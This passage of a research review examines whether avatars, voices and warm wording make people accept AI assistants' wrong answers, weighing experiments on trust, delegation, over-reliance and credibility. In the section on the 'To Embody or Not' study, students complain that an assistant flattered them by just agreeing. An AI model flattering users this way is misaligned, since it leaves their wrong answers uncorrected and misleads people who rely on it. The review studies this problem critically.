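*Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents* (Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl, 2024) repeated the experiment with a vocabulary task. Sixty people guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. For each word, they guessed alone, saw an agent's recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. The agents were a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, and the share of their recommendations that were right fell from 100% to 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%.

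Trust declined differently across the agents, but Hapsari and colleagues found little evidence that it was resilient for any of them. Uncertainty is unlikely to explain the conflict with the earlier result, because people guessing the meaning of foreign words were presumably unsure of their answers, which should have made the effect strongest.

The study's design offers a better explanation. Each participant dealt with all four agents, so after seeing one or two fail, they may have expected the others to fail too. The words were also divided among many conditions. If the researchers divided them evenly, each participant got only six recommendations from each agent at each level of reliability, so each acceptance changed a person's rate by 17 percentage points. Averaging over 60 people removes much of that noise, but the study could still have missed a small effect.

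It is plausible that users will keep relying on a failing avatar for longer than on a failing chatbot, but this is not well established.

### People trust a humanlike adviser more but don't take more of its advice

Both experiments on declining advice asked people how much they trusted the adviser. Kulms and Kopp (2019), in *More human-likeness, more trust?*, compared trust ratings with people's behaviour in a task where they worked towards a joint goal with a computer, a virtual figure or a human. People said they trusted the more humanlike partners more, but only the quality of the advice, not the partner's human likeness, affected whether they adopted it.

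*Mobile Health Interventions* describes an experiment in which Lee and Nass showed students the opinions of one to four fictional participants before asking for their own. The participants appeared as text boxes, stick figures or animated characters with facial expressions and body movements. The students rated the animated characters as the most trustworthy and competent, but conformed most to the text boxes.

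Some studies measured only how much trust people said they had. In *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots*, people were less willing to trust a robot with their belongings, their personal information or someone vulnerable if it didn't have a humanlike body.

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, found the same gap between trust and behaviour in much of the earlier research they reviewed. In one investment game, people preferred partners with more realistic faces but entrusted no more money to them. There were exceptions. For example, young people, but not older people, trusted a medical app more and relied on it more when it showed a photograph of a young female doctor.

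Carter and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis by Yee and colleagues, who combined 25 studies published between 1996 and 2005. Adding a humanlike face had small positive effects on stated trust and behaviour, each explaining about 2% of the variation between people. That is a difference of roughly 0.3 standard deviations if half the participants saw a face. But "behaviour" included how well people did the task, so the result doesn't show that they accepted more wrong advice. Yee and colleagues were also concerned that participants might have been behaving as they thought the experimenters wanted.

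How much people say they trust an adviser can differ from how often they follow its advice, because a questionnaire asks about the adviser in general, while each decision is about a particular answer. The face may be what people remember most when they fill in the questionnaire. When they decide whether to accept an answer, they also have their own opinion, the content of the answer and the adviser's record so far. If these help them judge the advice, they don't need to rely on the face.

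However, part of the gap may come from the measurements. A seven-point trust scale can record small shifts in attitude, but a shift shows up in a decision to accept or reject an answer only if it is large enough to change that decision. An experiment might therefore detect a higher trust rating and miss an equally real but small change in behaviour.

### Does a face make wrong advice harder to recognise?

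Few of these experiments measured how well people could tell right advice from wrong. Carter and colleagues did, using a submarine simulator. They analysed results from 93 students, who looked through a periscope at 96 ships and identified each ship's type and direction. An automated aid called SAM offered an answer, which students could accept or replace with their own. SAM was right about half of the ships, and students learned after each one whether their final answer was correct.

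Some students saw SAM as a humanoid robot's face, while others saw a camera lens. To choose the face, the researchers had fifty other people compare ten robot faces, and they used the one most often picked as looking competent and trustworthy.

The face made no difference to trust, which averaged 4.93 in both groups. It also didn't affect how well people told SAM's right answers from its wrong ones. Their sensitivity, a signal detection measure of this ability, was 3.06 with the face and 2.87 with the lens. These results were about 3.7 times more likely if the face had no effect than if it had one, which is moderate evidence for no effect.

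The researchers had correctly told students that SAM worked well in clear conditions and badly in fog. Students could see the conditions on the screen and judge when SAM was likely to be wrong, so they had less reason to be influenced by a face. Users of a general-purpose assistant seldom know so precisely where it will fail.

The face was also a still picture, so the experiment didn't test gaze or gesture. Students rated it no more humanlike than the lens (1.46 against 1.56), although 17 people who later saw both pictures thought the face was much more humanlike. SAM's voice mattered more, because people became better at spotting its mistakes when its tone reflected how certain it was.

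In *Simple manipulations of anthropomorphism fail to induce perceptions of humanness* (Cockram, Bartlett and McCarley, 2023), participants judged whether a hypothetical nuclear reactor was safe or in danger, sometimes with help from an automated agent that was right 93% of the time. Changes meant to make the agent seem more human failed to do so, and they didn't increase trust in it or improve people's performance.

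The agent was so accurate that people who accepted more of its advice would usually have done better. Performance didn't improve, which suggests that the humanlike features didn't make people much more likely to accept the advice. But there was no evidence that participants saw any version as more humanlike than another. The experiment shows only that those particular features didn't work, and a convincingly humanlike agent might still have an effect.

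*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, concludes that controlled studies since the arrival of generative AI haven't shown a clear causal effect of humanlike design on trust, but it doesn't rule out an effect that develops over longer use. The review also recommends that researchers ask participants how human an agent seems instead of assuming that a humanlike design worked.

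### When a smile is the advice

Moradinezhad and Solovey made facial expressions the only advice people got, whereas in most experiments a face accompanies the advice. Thirty-five people answered general knowledge questions, each with nine possible answers, while a silent face appeared at the side of the screen. When they moved the cursor over an answer, the face might nod, smile, frown or shake its head. A vigorous nod with a big smile marked the recommended answer.

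A helpful face gave this signal for the right answer on 80% of questions and for a wrong answer on the rest. An unhelpful face gave it for the right answer on only 20%. Each participant answered 50 questions with one face and then 50 with another, which might or might not be as helpful as the first.

People got more questions right with a helpful face and trusted it more. But some followed a face's recommendation over their own answer even when they were fairly certain they were right. They also tended to rely on the faces for the first questions, which more than 85% of people in an earlier test had answered correctly without help.

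This experiment shows that people can over-rely on a nod and a smile. It had no version without a face, so we can't tell whether the face caused the over-reliance. A green light beside the recommended answer might have misled people just as often. The experiment still shows how an avatar could mislead users without saying anything false. If an assistant's animation software makes it nod while the user is considering a wrong answer, the user may take the nod as confirmation.

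In a pilot study, 11 students tended to rely completely on a face that was right more than 80% of the time, even after seeing it make a few mistakes, and to ignore one that was right less than 20% of the time. These were informal observations of very few people, but they suggest that a mostly accurate assistant may get little scrutiny.

People also trusted a helpful face more when the other face they had worked with was unhelpful than when both were helpful. They may therefore trust an avatar more if they have just used a bad chatbot. The same contrast could affect trust in experiments where each participant tries several versions of an assistant.

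### When two avatars disagree

A user may also have to choose between two assistants that give conflicting answers. de Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues (2026) studied this choice with 21 people in *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars*. Participants had three minutes to switch off a beeping, flashing device. Through a mixed-reality headset, they saw two avatars standing in front of them. The avatars' instructions conflicted at three points, such as which cable to remove.

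Both avatars came from recordings of the same actor. One was a detailed computer-generated character, and the other was a three-dimensional video image. Participants rated them about equally for trust and social presence, and didn't consistently follow either one when the two gave conflicting advice.

The order in which the avatars spoke mattered more. Participants followed the first instruction they heard in 65% of the 57 conflicts, and in more than 70% of those at each of the first two points. Many switched between the avatars or tried to follow both. Participants found the task rushed and frustrating, so they may have acted on the first instruction because they had no time to compare the two.

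A talking assistant could therefore gain influence by answering faster than other assistants, whether or not its face is convincing. But the experiment doesn't measure over-reliance, because following either set of instructions would have switched off the device. With 21 people, it also had little chance of detecting a difference between the avatars smaller than about 0.64 standard deviations. Since both avatars had realistic bodies, it can't show whether people would have preferred an avatar to a voice or a text message.

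### Letting an agent do the whole task

Embodied assistants increasingly act for their users as well as advise them. A user who delegates a task may never see the assistant's individual decisions, and so may have no chance to reject a wrong one. For delegated tasks, the question is whether a humanlike figure makes people more willing to delegate.

In a survey of 100 people for Sun's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Delegation to Virtual Agents in Critical Scenarios*, respondents preferred agents that looked like humans or humanoids to those that looked like animals, objects or symbols. But when 75 people worked with virtual agents, an agent's ability to infer what others believe had no consistent effect on whether they delegated to it. Participants' own performance mattered more, and those who did better at the task were less inclined to delegate it.

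Another of Sun's experiments compared an agent that tried to build rapport with one that avoided it, and found only a limited influence on delegation. With 15 people divided between the two agents, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Two other experiments, with 30 people each, compared more and less immersive displays, and people made similar decisions with both. Sun concludes that people delegate critical tasks mainly on rational grounds, and advises developers to improve an agent's performance before adding more social cues.

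*Performance rather than reputation affects humans' trust towards an artificial agent* supports the same conclusion. In a cooperative game of Tetris, 253 people could delegate to a virtual agent that had a good or bad reputation and then played well or badly. Reputation influenced how much they said they trusted the agent, but the study concludes that performance is what affects trust. These participants could watch the agent play, whereas someone who asks an assistant to compare insurance policies may not find out for years whether its advice was bad.

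## Do language-model avatars mislead users more than text chat does?

There is no good evidence that language-model avatars mislead users more than text chat does, but no experiment seems to have tested this properly. In the direct comparisons so far, people have mostly rated text chat as more competent or trustworthy than a talking figure, or seen little difference. None of those comparisons included deliberate errors, so they can't show which version leads people to accept more wrong answers. Text chat also misleads people so easily that adding an avatar may not make them accept many more errors.

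### Text chat already misleads people

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in which the AI's advice was nearly always wrong. The questions were about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Text on the internet rarely mentions such details, so language models tend to make up an answer. Participants could always say they didn't know.

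In the third experiment, some participants could ask for an AI's answer to each of six questions. Some also had money at stake. They earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for "I don't know".

| Third experiment | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly | Confidence (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI, no money | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
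| No AI, money | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
| AI, money | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

People with access to the AI answered more questions but got fewer right, so the AI led them to give wrong answers to some questions they would otherwise have got right. Across all the groups with no money at stake, accuracy was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it.

People asked for the AI's answer to an average of 5.44 of the six questions when no money was at stake, and still to 4.93 when it was. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as it does in many search engines, and again almost nobody said "I don't know".

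These experiments used a weak model, Step 3.5 Flash. Marcoccia and colleagues found that stronger models often answered the same questions correctly, although all the stronger models they checked failed on the hardest question. The experiments therefore show how people respond to wrong answers, but they don't measure how often people will encounter them. People might also be more cautious about advice on subjects they know better than the background details of a film.

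In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions people could reason about, mostly in physics and probability. Participants answered 30 questions, then discussed five of them with a language model by text for up to five minutes each. The researchers instructed the model to argue for a particular answer. With some participants it argued for the right answer in all of the first four conversations, and with others in none of them.

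When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, a model with a perfect record persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for a model that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the model with a perfect record did no better (38%) than the one that had always been wrong (48%).

These figures include cases in which the model argued for the right answer, so they aren't over-reliance rates. But Jones and colleagues found only limited evidence that arguing for the truth made the model more persuasive, except among participants who were already very confident in their position.

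Another of their experiments compared a language model with human advisers, all communicating by text. Participants followed the model 83% of the time and the humans 65% of the time. The human advisers were other participants and may have argued less well. Still, the result gives little reason to think an assistant would gain influence by seeming more like a person.

### How much more could an avatar mislead people?

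If most people already accept wrong advice in text, an avatar can't add much. The film experiments allow a rough estimate of how much room is left. Participants didn't answer before seeing the advice, but the group without AI shows how many of them would have been right. This gives

share of right answers lost = (accuracy without AI − accuracy with wrong advice) ÷ accuracy without AI.

In the experiment where the AI's answer appeared automatically and no money was at stake, people were right 27% of the time without AI and 7% with it. They therefore missed about 74% of the questions they would otherwise have got right, which is roughly their over-reliance rate. With money at stake, accuracy with AI rose to 14%, so they missed about 48%. Even an avatar that made people accept every wrong answer could have raised over-reliance by only 26 percentage points without money at stake and 52 with it.

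A realistic effect would be much smaller. Suppose an avatar multiplies the odds of accepting a wrong answer by 1.5. Over-reliance would rise from 74% to 81% without money at stake and from 48% to 58% with it. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, experimenters would need about 550 independent decisions from each group without money at stake and 380 with it. They could easily miss an avatar's effect if over-reliance is already very high.

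In the drone experiments by Holbrook and colleagues, people abandoned 65% of the answers that a scripted text-box machine disputed, so there was also limited room for embodiment to raise that rate.

Text doesn't always have so much influence, which limits this argument. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how much to donate after talking to a language model, talking to a person or getting no advice. Donations did not differ between the three groups. Where text has no detectable effect, an avatar could have much more influence, though people may also have firmer views about their own money than about film trivia.

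An avatar also has room to increase persuasion when people find out that their assistant makes mistakes. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, a consistently wrong text assistant persuaded people only 21% of the time when they received feedback. If a face makes people slower to lose trust, as the disputed research on trust resilience suggests, the difference between an avatar and text should be largest when people get such feedback. Experiments that never tell participants whether they were right can't detect this effect.

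An avatar could also make users more confident in wrong answers without changing how many they accept. More confident users are presumably less likely to check those answers later.

### A talking avatar seemed less competent than text chat

Wang, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *To Embody or Not*, had 20 students in Singapore work on two survival problems. In each, students imagined they had survived a plane crash and decided which of 15 items were most worth salvaging. They first worked alone, then discussed the problem with a language model. The model was presented either as a text chat or as a lifelike middle-aged man who spoke aloud, with matching lip movements and facial animation.

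| Result | Text chat | Talking avatar |
|---|---|---|
| Competence (out of 7) | 4.26 | 3.54 |
| Sociability (out of 7) | 5.18 | 4.82 |
| Found it useful for the task | 17 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Would work with it again | 16 of 20 | 11 of 20 |
| Complained that it just agreed with them | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

The difference in competence was statistically significant (p = .01), while the difference in sociability fell just short (p = .06). However, the researchers compared six such ratings, and the competence result would narrowly miss significance after a standard correction for multiple comparisons.

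The complaints about flattery fit the idea that a face makes empty agreement easier to notice. One student said the avatar "can change his mind easily", whereas another described the text agent's similar behaviour as "open to suggestions". Wang and colleagues suggest that a body usually adds credibility but can reduce it when the model flatters users. But there were only eight complaints, and if each were equally likely to concern either version, a split at least this uneven would occur about 29% of the time.

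A bigger problem is that students always used the avatar for the desert scenario and text chat for the tundra scenario. The researchers varied only the order. The model may have given worse advice about deserts, or students may have found that scenario harder. Either would make the avatar look less competent. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the scenarios may also explain why students wrote more negative messages to the avatar.

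The experiment also could not isolate the effect of a face, because the avatar spoke. A voice can change people's impressions even without a body. In *Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024), an online experiment with 2,165 people, adding speech to text made a supposed language model seem more human.

Wang and colleagues measured behaviour only through the students' messages, including their length, grammar and tone. They did not plant errors in the agent's advice or report how far students moved towards it. The students had worked on each problem before discussing it, so comparing their answers before and after the discussion would have shown how much each version of the agent influenced them.

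The usual measure of over-reliance also misses the harm done by flattery. It counts people who switch from a right answer to a wrong one, but a flattering assistant harms users by agreeing with answers that are already wrong. An avatar that makes flattery more obvious might prevent some of that harm without changing the over-reliance rate.

### Health information from a homemade robot

An earlier study, *Trust by Interface* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), is often relevant to discussions of embodiment because it used the same language model, GPT-4, with every interface. Sixteen people looked up health topics, such as vitamin D and the causes of memory loss, through a chat page, an Amazon Echo smart speaker and a homemade robot with a speaker inside. They then rated how much they trusted the information.

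They trusted it more from the chat page than from the robot (p = .024). Trust did not differ significantly between the chat page and the smart speaker (p = .628) or between the speaker and the robot (p = .122). The first result suggests that the robot's body may have affected trust, but the comparison between the speaker and the robot is a more direct test of that, and it was inconclusive.

In interviews, participants said they trusted text partly because they were used to it. Some compared the chat page to WhatsApp, and others liked being able to go back and compare answers. Text's advantage in familiarity may shrink as people get used to talking assistants, but it will remain easier to review unless the assistant also provides a transcript.

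Results from a homemade robot are also weak evidence of how people respond to a professionally animated face on a screen. The researchers did not vary gaze or gesture, deliberately include errors, or record whether people acted on the information. If most of GPT-4's answers were right, the extra trust in text was probably a good thing.

### An avatar that explains privacy policies

In *Who Explains Privacy Policies to Me?*, Freiberger, Dresch and colleagues (2026) built an assistant for a virtual-reality app store. One version showed its answers in a chat panel, and the other had a gesturing figure behind a desk speak them aloud. Both used GPT-4o and showed the same red, yellow and green privacy ratings. Twenty-one people first used the store without help, then tried both assistants, choosing from a different set of three apps each time.

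Some participants found the figure natural and engaging, but one "hated having someone stare", and others disliked having to listen at its pace. Several wanted to read its answers or look back at earlier ones. The chat panel let them do both, and one participant valued being able to "thoroughly understand and check" what the assistant had written.

These comments support the idea that speech makes answers harder to check. But they come from interviews, and nobody tested whether people using the chat panel caught more mistakes. The chat panel kept a transcript and the avatar didn't, so that may explain the difference, rather than the avatar's body.

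Participants in the study either picked one of three apps to install or rejected all three. Those choices could have revealed over-reliance if the assistant had misdescribed one of the privacy policies, but the researchers planted no such errors, and the apps differed between versions. People also often used the coloured ratings to rule out apps, which would have made the avatar's influence harder to see.

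### An avatar made a museum guide more engaging

*Voice, Text, or Embodied AI Avatar?* (2026) came closer to isolating the effect of a body. Seventy-five people visited a virtual version of a Thai textile museum and asked a guide based on GPT-4o a fixed list of questions. One group only heard the guide, another also saw subtitles, and the third saw a figure that moved its lips but didn't gesture. The guide drew on the same museum database in every version.

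| Mean rating (out of 5) | Voice only | Voice and subtitles | Voice and avatar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 3.55 | 3.63 | 3.97 |
| Quality of the information | 3.81 | 4.13 | 3.84 |

Adding the avatar to the voice made the visit more engaging but hardly changed how people rated the information, including its accuracy and trustworthiness (p = .74). Another virtual-museum study, *The Effects of LLM-Empowered Chatbots and Avatar Guides*, also found that people were more engaged with an avatar than with a chatbot or text labels.

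Subtitles, by contrast, raised the information rating by about 0.3 points. The guide's answers came from the same source with or without subtitles, so people who saw subtitles rated much the same information more highly, which isn't necessarily a reason to prefer text. If the guide had been wrong, subtitles might have helped people notice the mistake or made it more convincing.

The individual ratings of information quality were also unusually similar, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 within each group. Such a small spread makes a modest difference between groups look very large statistically, so the experiment is worth repeating before anyone relies on the result.

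The museum study had no text-only group and no planted errors. People asked slightly more questions with the avatar (15.4 on average) than with voice only (13.9), but the study didn't record whether they believed the answers. The avatar made no gestures, so the study can't show what gestures add.

### A larger experiment with a teaching assistant

The largest of these comparisons, *The Effects of Embodiment and Personality Expression on Learning* (Sonlu, Bendiksen and colleagues, 2024), had 210 participants. Each chose the least familiar of six subjects, such as string theory or quantum computing, and asked an assistant based on GPT-3.5 at least five questions about it. The assistant took one of three forms:

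- a voice with text on the screen
- the same voice with an animated figure
- the same voice with a figure whose face, gaze and movements also expressed a personality.

In each form, the assistant was either friendly and outgoing or reserved and curt. The expressive figure smiled and made eye contact when it was friendly, and looked tense and avoided eye contact when it was curt.

The assistant's form had no significant effect on how much people thought they had learned, how engaged they were or how highly they rated its quality. Friendliness did raise engagement. *Effects of Embodiment and Personality in LLM-Based Conversational Agents* (2025), the published version of the study, also emphasises personality rather than the body. The sample was large enough to detect a medium effect, but the study could have missed a small one.

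Making the assistant friendly also changed its wording, and warm wording may affect reliance by itself. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) investigates that possibility. Gaze changed together with posture, facial expression and movement, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of any one of them. The version without a figure also spoke aloud, so it wasn't ordinary text chat.

The researchers did not test what people had learned, but they asked participants to explain their subject and classified the explanations by length. Only 28 of the 70 people who met the expressive figure gave a short explanation, compared with 44 of 70 for the plain figure and 39 of 70 for no figure. The expressive figure may have held people's attention better. But a long explanation can repeat the assistant's mistakes as easily as its correct statements, and the researchers didn't plan this comparison as a test of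 the figure's effect.

Participants chose subjects they barely knew, so they would have struggled to spot a mistake. Researchers could use the same setup to study over-reliance by having the assistant sometimes give a wrong explanation.

### What people expect from a body

People who use AI companions seem to expect that giving the AI a body would increase trust. In interviews for *If I Can See You* (2026), one user said that a human-sized figure would help them trust their AI partner more. Others worried about a figure that guides them through a physical space, because a wrong direction could make them fall down the stairs.

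That risk has no close equivalent in text chat. Someone walking beside a virtual guide has little time to consider whether it is right, and may treat its movements as instructions. But these were predictions, and people can misjudge how much a design will influence them.

Studies of existing assistants don't consistently find that avatars raise trust. In *Investigating AI in Peer Support via Multi-Module System-Driven Embodied Conversational Agents* (2025), people gave a voice-only assistant an average trust rating of 7.5 out of 10, and a virtual human with a voice 7.05. They also rated the voice-only version more effective (8.15 against 7.2). These are simple averages, so the differences could be due to chance.

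In *How Embodiment Changes AI Tutoring* (2026), students at two European universities found an avatar tutor's voice more helpful than its appearance. They also used some of their messages to ask about the character or test how human it was. If an avatar encourages people to talk about it, they may have less time to question its answers.

### No study combines errors, behaviour and non-verbal cues

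A direct test would plant errors in an assistant's answers, vary only its gaze or gestures, and record whether people accept the errors. No published experiment with a language-model avatar appears to do all three, although several 2026 studies do one or two.

Two virtual-reality studies focused on gestures. The 18 participants in *Wait for It* rated an avatar as more intelligent when it gestured while preparing an answer than when it gave no signal (4.06 against 3.61 out of 5), but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. In *Dynamic Multimodal Expression Generation for LLM-Driven Pedagogical Agents* (2026), a virtual teacher's gestures and expressive speech each made people more comfortable, by similar amounts. Both studies show that researchers can vary a language-model avatar's gestures separately, but neither tested whether people accepted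 wrong answers.

Yang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *On the Intelligence and Knowledgeability of Virtual Agents*, came closer to testing errors. Twenty-four people did jigsaw puzzles with a virtual partner while talking to it about the picture. The researchers varied how well the partner solved the puzzle and how much it knew about art. Its puzzle-solving ability affected trust, rapport and the sense of sharing a space with it. An assistant's performance can therefore change how present it feels, so it is risky to assume that presence caused any change in trust. Every partner had a body, so the study did not compare avatars with text chat.

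Researchers can already measure over-reliance on text assistants. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments that paired wrong answers with different explanations, expressions of uncertainty or levels of politeness. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), 77 people worked with a model that supplied plausible misinformation, while software recorded their mouse and keyboard activity. People who over-relied on the model kept returning to its answers, while more careful users tended to edit text after pasting it. Users can't copy and paste speech, so a talking avatar would leave fewer of these traces, and a fair comparison would have to look at people's final answers.

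| Study | Planted errors? | Behaviour measured? | Gaze or gesture varied alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Yes | Yes, final answers | No, text only |
| Wang and colleagues | No | Messages, but not reliance | No |
| Sun and colleagues | No | No | No |
| Freiberger and colleagues | No | App choices, but not reliance | No |
| *Voice, Text, or Embodied AI Avatar?* | No | Questions asked, but not reliance | No |
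| Sonlu and colleagues | No | Length of explanations only | No, combined with other cues |
| *Wait for It* | No | No | Yes, gesture |
| Yang and colleagues | Poor puzzle-solving | Puzzle-solving, but not reliance | No |

Some avatars received low ratings, but no errors were planted in their answers, so the ratings can't show whether people would reject more of the avatars' wrong answers or more of their right ones.

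## Is it the body, the voice or the wording that changes reliance?

The evidence that wording makes people accept an AI assistant's errors is stronger than the evidence for voice or body, but it comes mainly from one experiment with 199 people. In that experiment, a warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with a text chatbot's wrong answers. Errors seem harder to notice when people hear an answer instead of reading it, but the studies that tested this measured how credible the answers seemed, not whether people adopted them. There is no similar evidence that giving a talking assistant a face or body makes people more likely to accept its errors.

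A company that replaces a text box with a talking figure often adds a voice and friendlier wording too, and may remove the written answer. If users then accept more errors, the cause may be one of these other changes rather than the figure itself.

### A warm style increases agreement with wrong answers

In *The Decision to Verify*, people answered six multiple-choice questions, such as which man-eating animal has killed the most people. A chatbot based on GPT-4.1 gave an answer to each question, and three of its six answers were wrong. Participants could search the web or ask another chatbot.

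About half the participants saw a neutral chatbot, and the rest saw a warm one. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had the warm chatbot rewrite the neutral answers. Each warm answer began with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the topic further.

Warmth multiplied the odds of agreeing with a wrong answer by about 2.1 (a coefficient of 0.72, p = .030), with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.1 to 3.9. For someone who was average in other respects, the published models imply roughly these rates:

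| Estimated from the published models | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Agree with right answers | 75% | 85% |
| Agree with wrong answers | 35% | 53% |
| Discernment | 40 points | 32 points |

Warmth seems to make people agree more with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. The researchers stress that the effect was significant only when the chatbot was wrong. But the effect on agreement with right answers was nearly as large (0.66, p = .057), so there is little reason to think warmth makes wrong answers especially convincing. Discernment falls in the table mostly because people already agreed with most of the right answers, which left less room for an increase.

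Warmth also did not significantly reduce accuracy when the chatbot was wrong (p = .347). Agreement could rise without accuracy falling because every question had three wrong options. Someone who would otherwise have chosen a different wrong option could agree with the chatbot and be no less accurate. Participants didn't answer before seeing the chatbot's suggestion, so we can't tell how many gave up a right answer. The researchers call the effect of warmth indirect because it changed agreement without clearly changing accuracy or how often people checked.

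The result needs to be replicated. The researchers tested warmth in five models of people's answers, and a p-value of .030 would not be significant after a standard correction for five tests. But the experiment may understate how much warmth matters, because participants already rated the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 for warmth, compared with 5.66 for the warm one. Only seven people mentioned warmth when they explained how they had decided whom to believe, and four of them held it against the chatbot.

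### Chatty health misinformation seems more credible

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar tested a more conversational style with 477 people, who thought they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and got a false answer. According to McVerry, one answer was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

People trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational. Liao and Sundar suggest this is because a chatty tone weakens the negative machine heuristic. But that heuristic concerns subjective judgments, and whether ginger works better than chemotherapy is a factual question. Sundar told McVerry that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question, which may be the simpler explanation.

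This experiment was larger than the one on warmth, but it measured trust and credibility, not reliance. All its answers were false, so it can't show whether a conversational style would have raised the credibility of true answers as much.

Friendly wording doesn't always raise trust. In *Conveying chatbot personality through conversational cues in social media messages*, Heppner (2024) had 168 people judge short chatbot messages. Sociable phrasing made the chatbots seem warmer and more human, but it didn't affect how competent they seemed or how much people trusted them. By contrast, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) found that warmth and cognitive empathy, the ability to understand another person's state of mind, both predicted trust across more than 2,000 interactions. The results may differ because warmth has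 more time to affect trust in a full conversation than in a single short message.

Researchers have studied wording enough for a meta-analysis of text-based assistants, *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025). But social responses are a much broader outcome than accepting wrong answers.

### Looking like a conversation may be enough

A chat window can affect people's judgment even when the words are the same as in an encyclopedia. Anderl, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational presentation mode increases credibility judgements during information search with ChatGPT*, showed this in two experiments with 1,222 people. Participants received short texts on topics such as appendicitis and the Titanic in one of three forms:

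- a static page that looked like an online encyclopedia
- a video of a chatbot typing out the text
- a voice assistant reading the text aloud.

Half the texts were accurate. In the first experiment, each inaccurate text contained two to four errors, some of them contradictions that readers could spot without knowing the subject. For instance, one text advised people who meet a wolf to make loud noises so that it wouldn't notice them. Participants rated how credible each text was. A larger gap between the ratings of accurate and inaccurate texts means better discernment, measured here with ratings instead of acceptance rates.

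| How well people told accurate from inaccurate texts | First experiment (556 people) | Second experiment (666 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Voice compared with static page | Worse (p < .001) | Worse (p = .008) |
| Voice compared with typed chat | Worse (p = .02) | No clear difference (p = .665) |
| Typed chat compared with static page | No clear difference (p = .212) | Worse (p = .029) |

Anderl and colleagues conclude that listening and a conversational format each make errors harder to detect. The first row supports this well, but it compares voice with a static page, which differ in both listening and format, so it can't separate the two effects. The other two rows do separate them, but each shows a clear difference in only one of the two experiments.

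If typed chat makes people less wary, it isn't a neutral baseline. An experiment that finds equal over-reliance on an avatar and a chatbot would then show only that the avatar is no worse than typed chat. Comparing both with a static page of the same words would also be useful.

The format also seems to affect what people think a system is for. Liu, Ma and Yao (2026), in *Tool, Assistant, or Advisor?*, had 345 business students choose headphones from the same set of products, presented as ordinary search results, an AI summary or a ready-made chatbot dialogue. About 31% of those who saw the dialogue belonged to a group that thought of the system as an advisor, compared with 17% of those who saw search results.

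People may follow an advisor more readily than a tool, but Liu and colleagues didn't include bad recommendations, so their results can't confirm this. The students' confidence in their choice depended most on how useful they found the system. They rated the dialogue no more conversational than the AI summary (3.74 against 3.83 out of 5), perhaps because they read the dialogue without typing anything themselves.

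### Errors are harder to catch by ear

Listeners have to check a spoken answer from memory while hearing the next sentence. In the wolf example, the advice and the reason for it contradict each other. A reader can see both on the page, but a listener who has already accepted the advice to make noise may not think back to it when the odd reason follows.

A spoken answer is even harder to compare with a source. The chatbots in the experiment on warmth gave links, but a web address read aloud is nearly useless. Someone who hears the name of an unfamiliar drug has to guess the spelling to look it up. A listener may also remember that a dose was "five something" but not whether it was milligrams or millilitres.

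Voice assistants also tend to leave things out. *Not the Same Protector* (2026), a study of how four leading models respond to an injured and distressed user, notes that models give much shorter answers by voice than in text. If the missing part is a caveat or a step in the reasoning, the listener loses a clue that the answer might be wrong.

The spoken version of an assistant may also make more mistakes than the text version. In *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (2025), GPT-5 was 24.7 percentage points more accurate in text than a voice system that used GPT-5 for its reasoning. The gap between text and voice versions of Google's Gemini was 39.7 points. These systems are more than a year old, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. Where a gap remains, listeners will accept more wrong answers than readers even if they are equally careful. For example, if people accept half of all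 wrong answers, and the text version is wrong 10% of the time and the voice version 20%, they will accept five errors per 100 answers in text and ten in voice.

### A voice may also persuade

A voice could make an answer more convincing even when the answer is easy to check. Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* by adding speech to text that stayed on the screen. Their 1,485 participants, a subset of those in an earlier experiment, rated answers attributed to a language model. The questions were about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking.

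People who also heard the answers rated them as slightly more accurate (reported odds ratio 1.12, 95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.22). The voice had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the system overall, or on whether they said they would check an answer elsewhere. All the answers were true, so the higher ratings were closer to correct. A voice might also raise ratings of false answers, but the study didn't include any.

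Cohn and colleagues also varied the wording, beginning some answers with "Here's what I found" and others with "Here's what the system found", but this made no difference. Participants saw the phrase 20 times, so they may have stopped reading it.

Voice doesn't seem to affect reliance by making the assistant feel more present. Anderl and colleagues asked participants how much they felt they were interacting with an intelligent being. Voice averaged lower than typed chat in both experiments (3.41 against 3.72 out of 7 in the first, 3.26 against 3.53 in the second), so presence can't easily explain why participants were worse at spotting spoken errors in the first. Participants said speech was slightly harder to understand than text but reported similar mental effort with both, which suggests they tried just as hard to follow speech but caught less.

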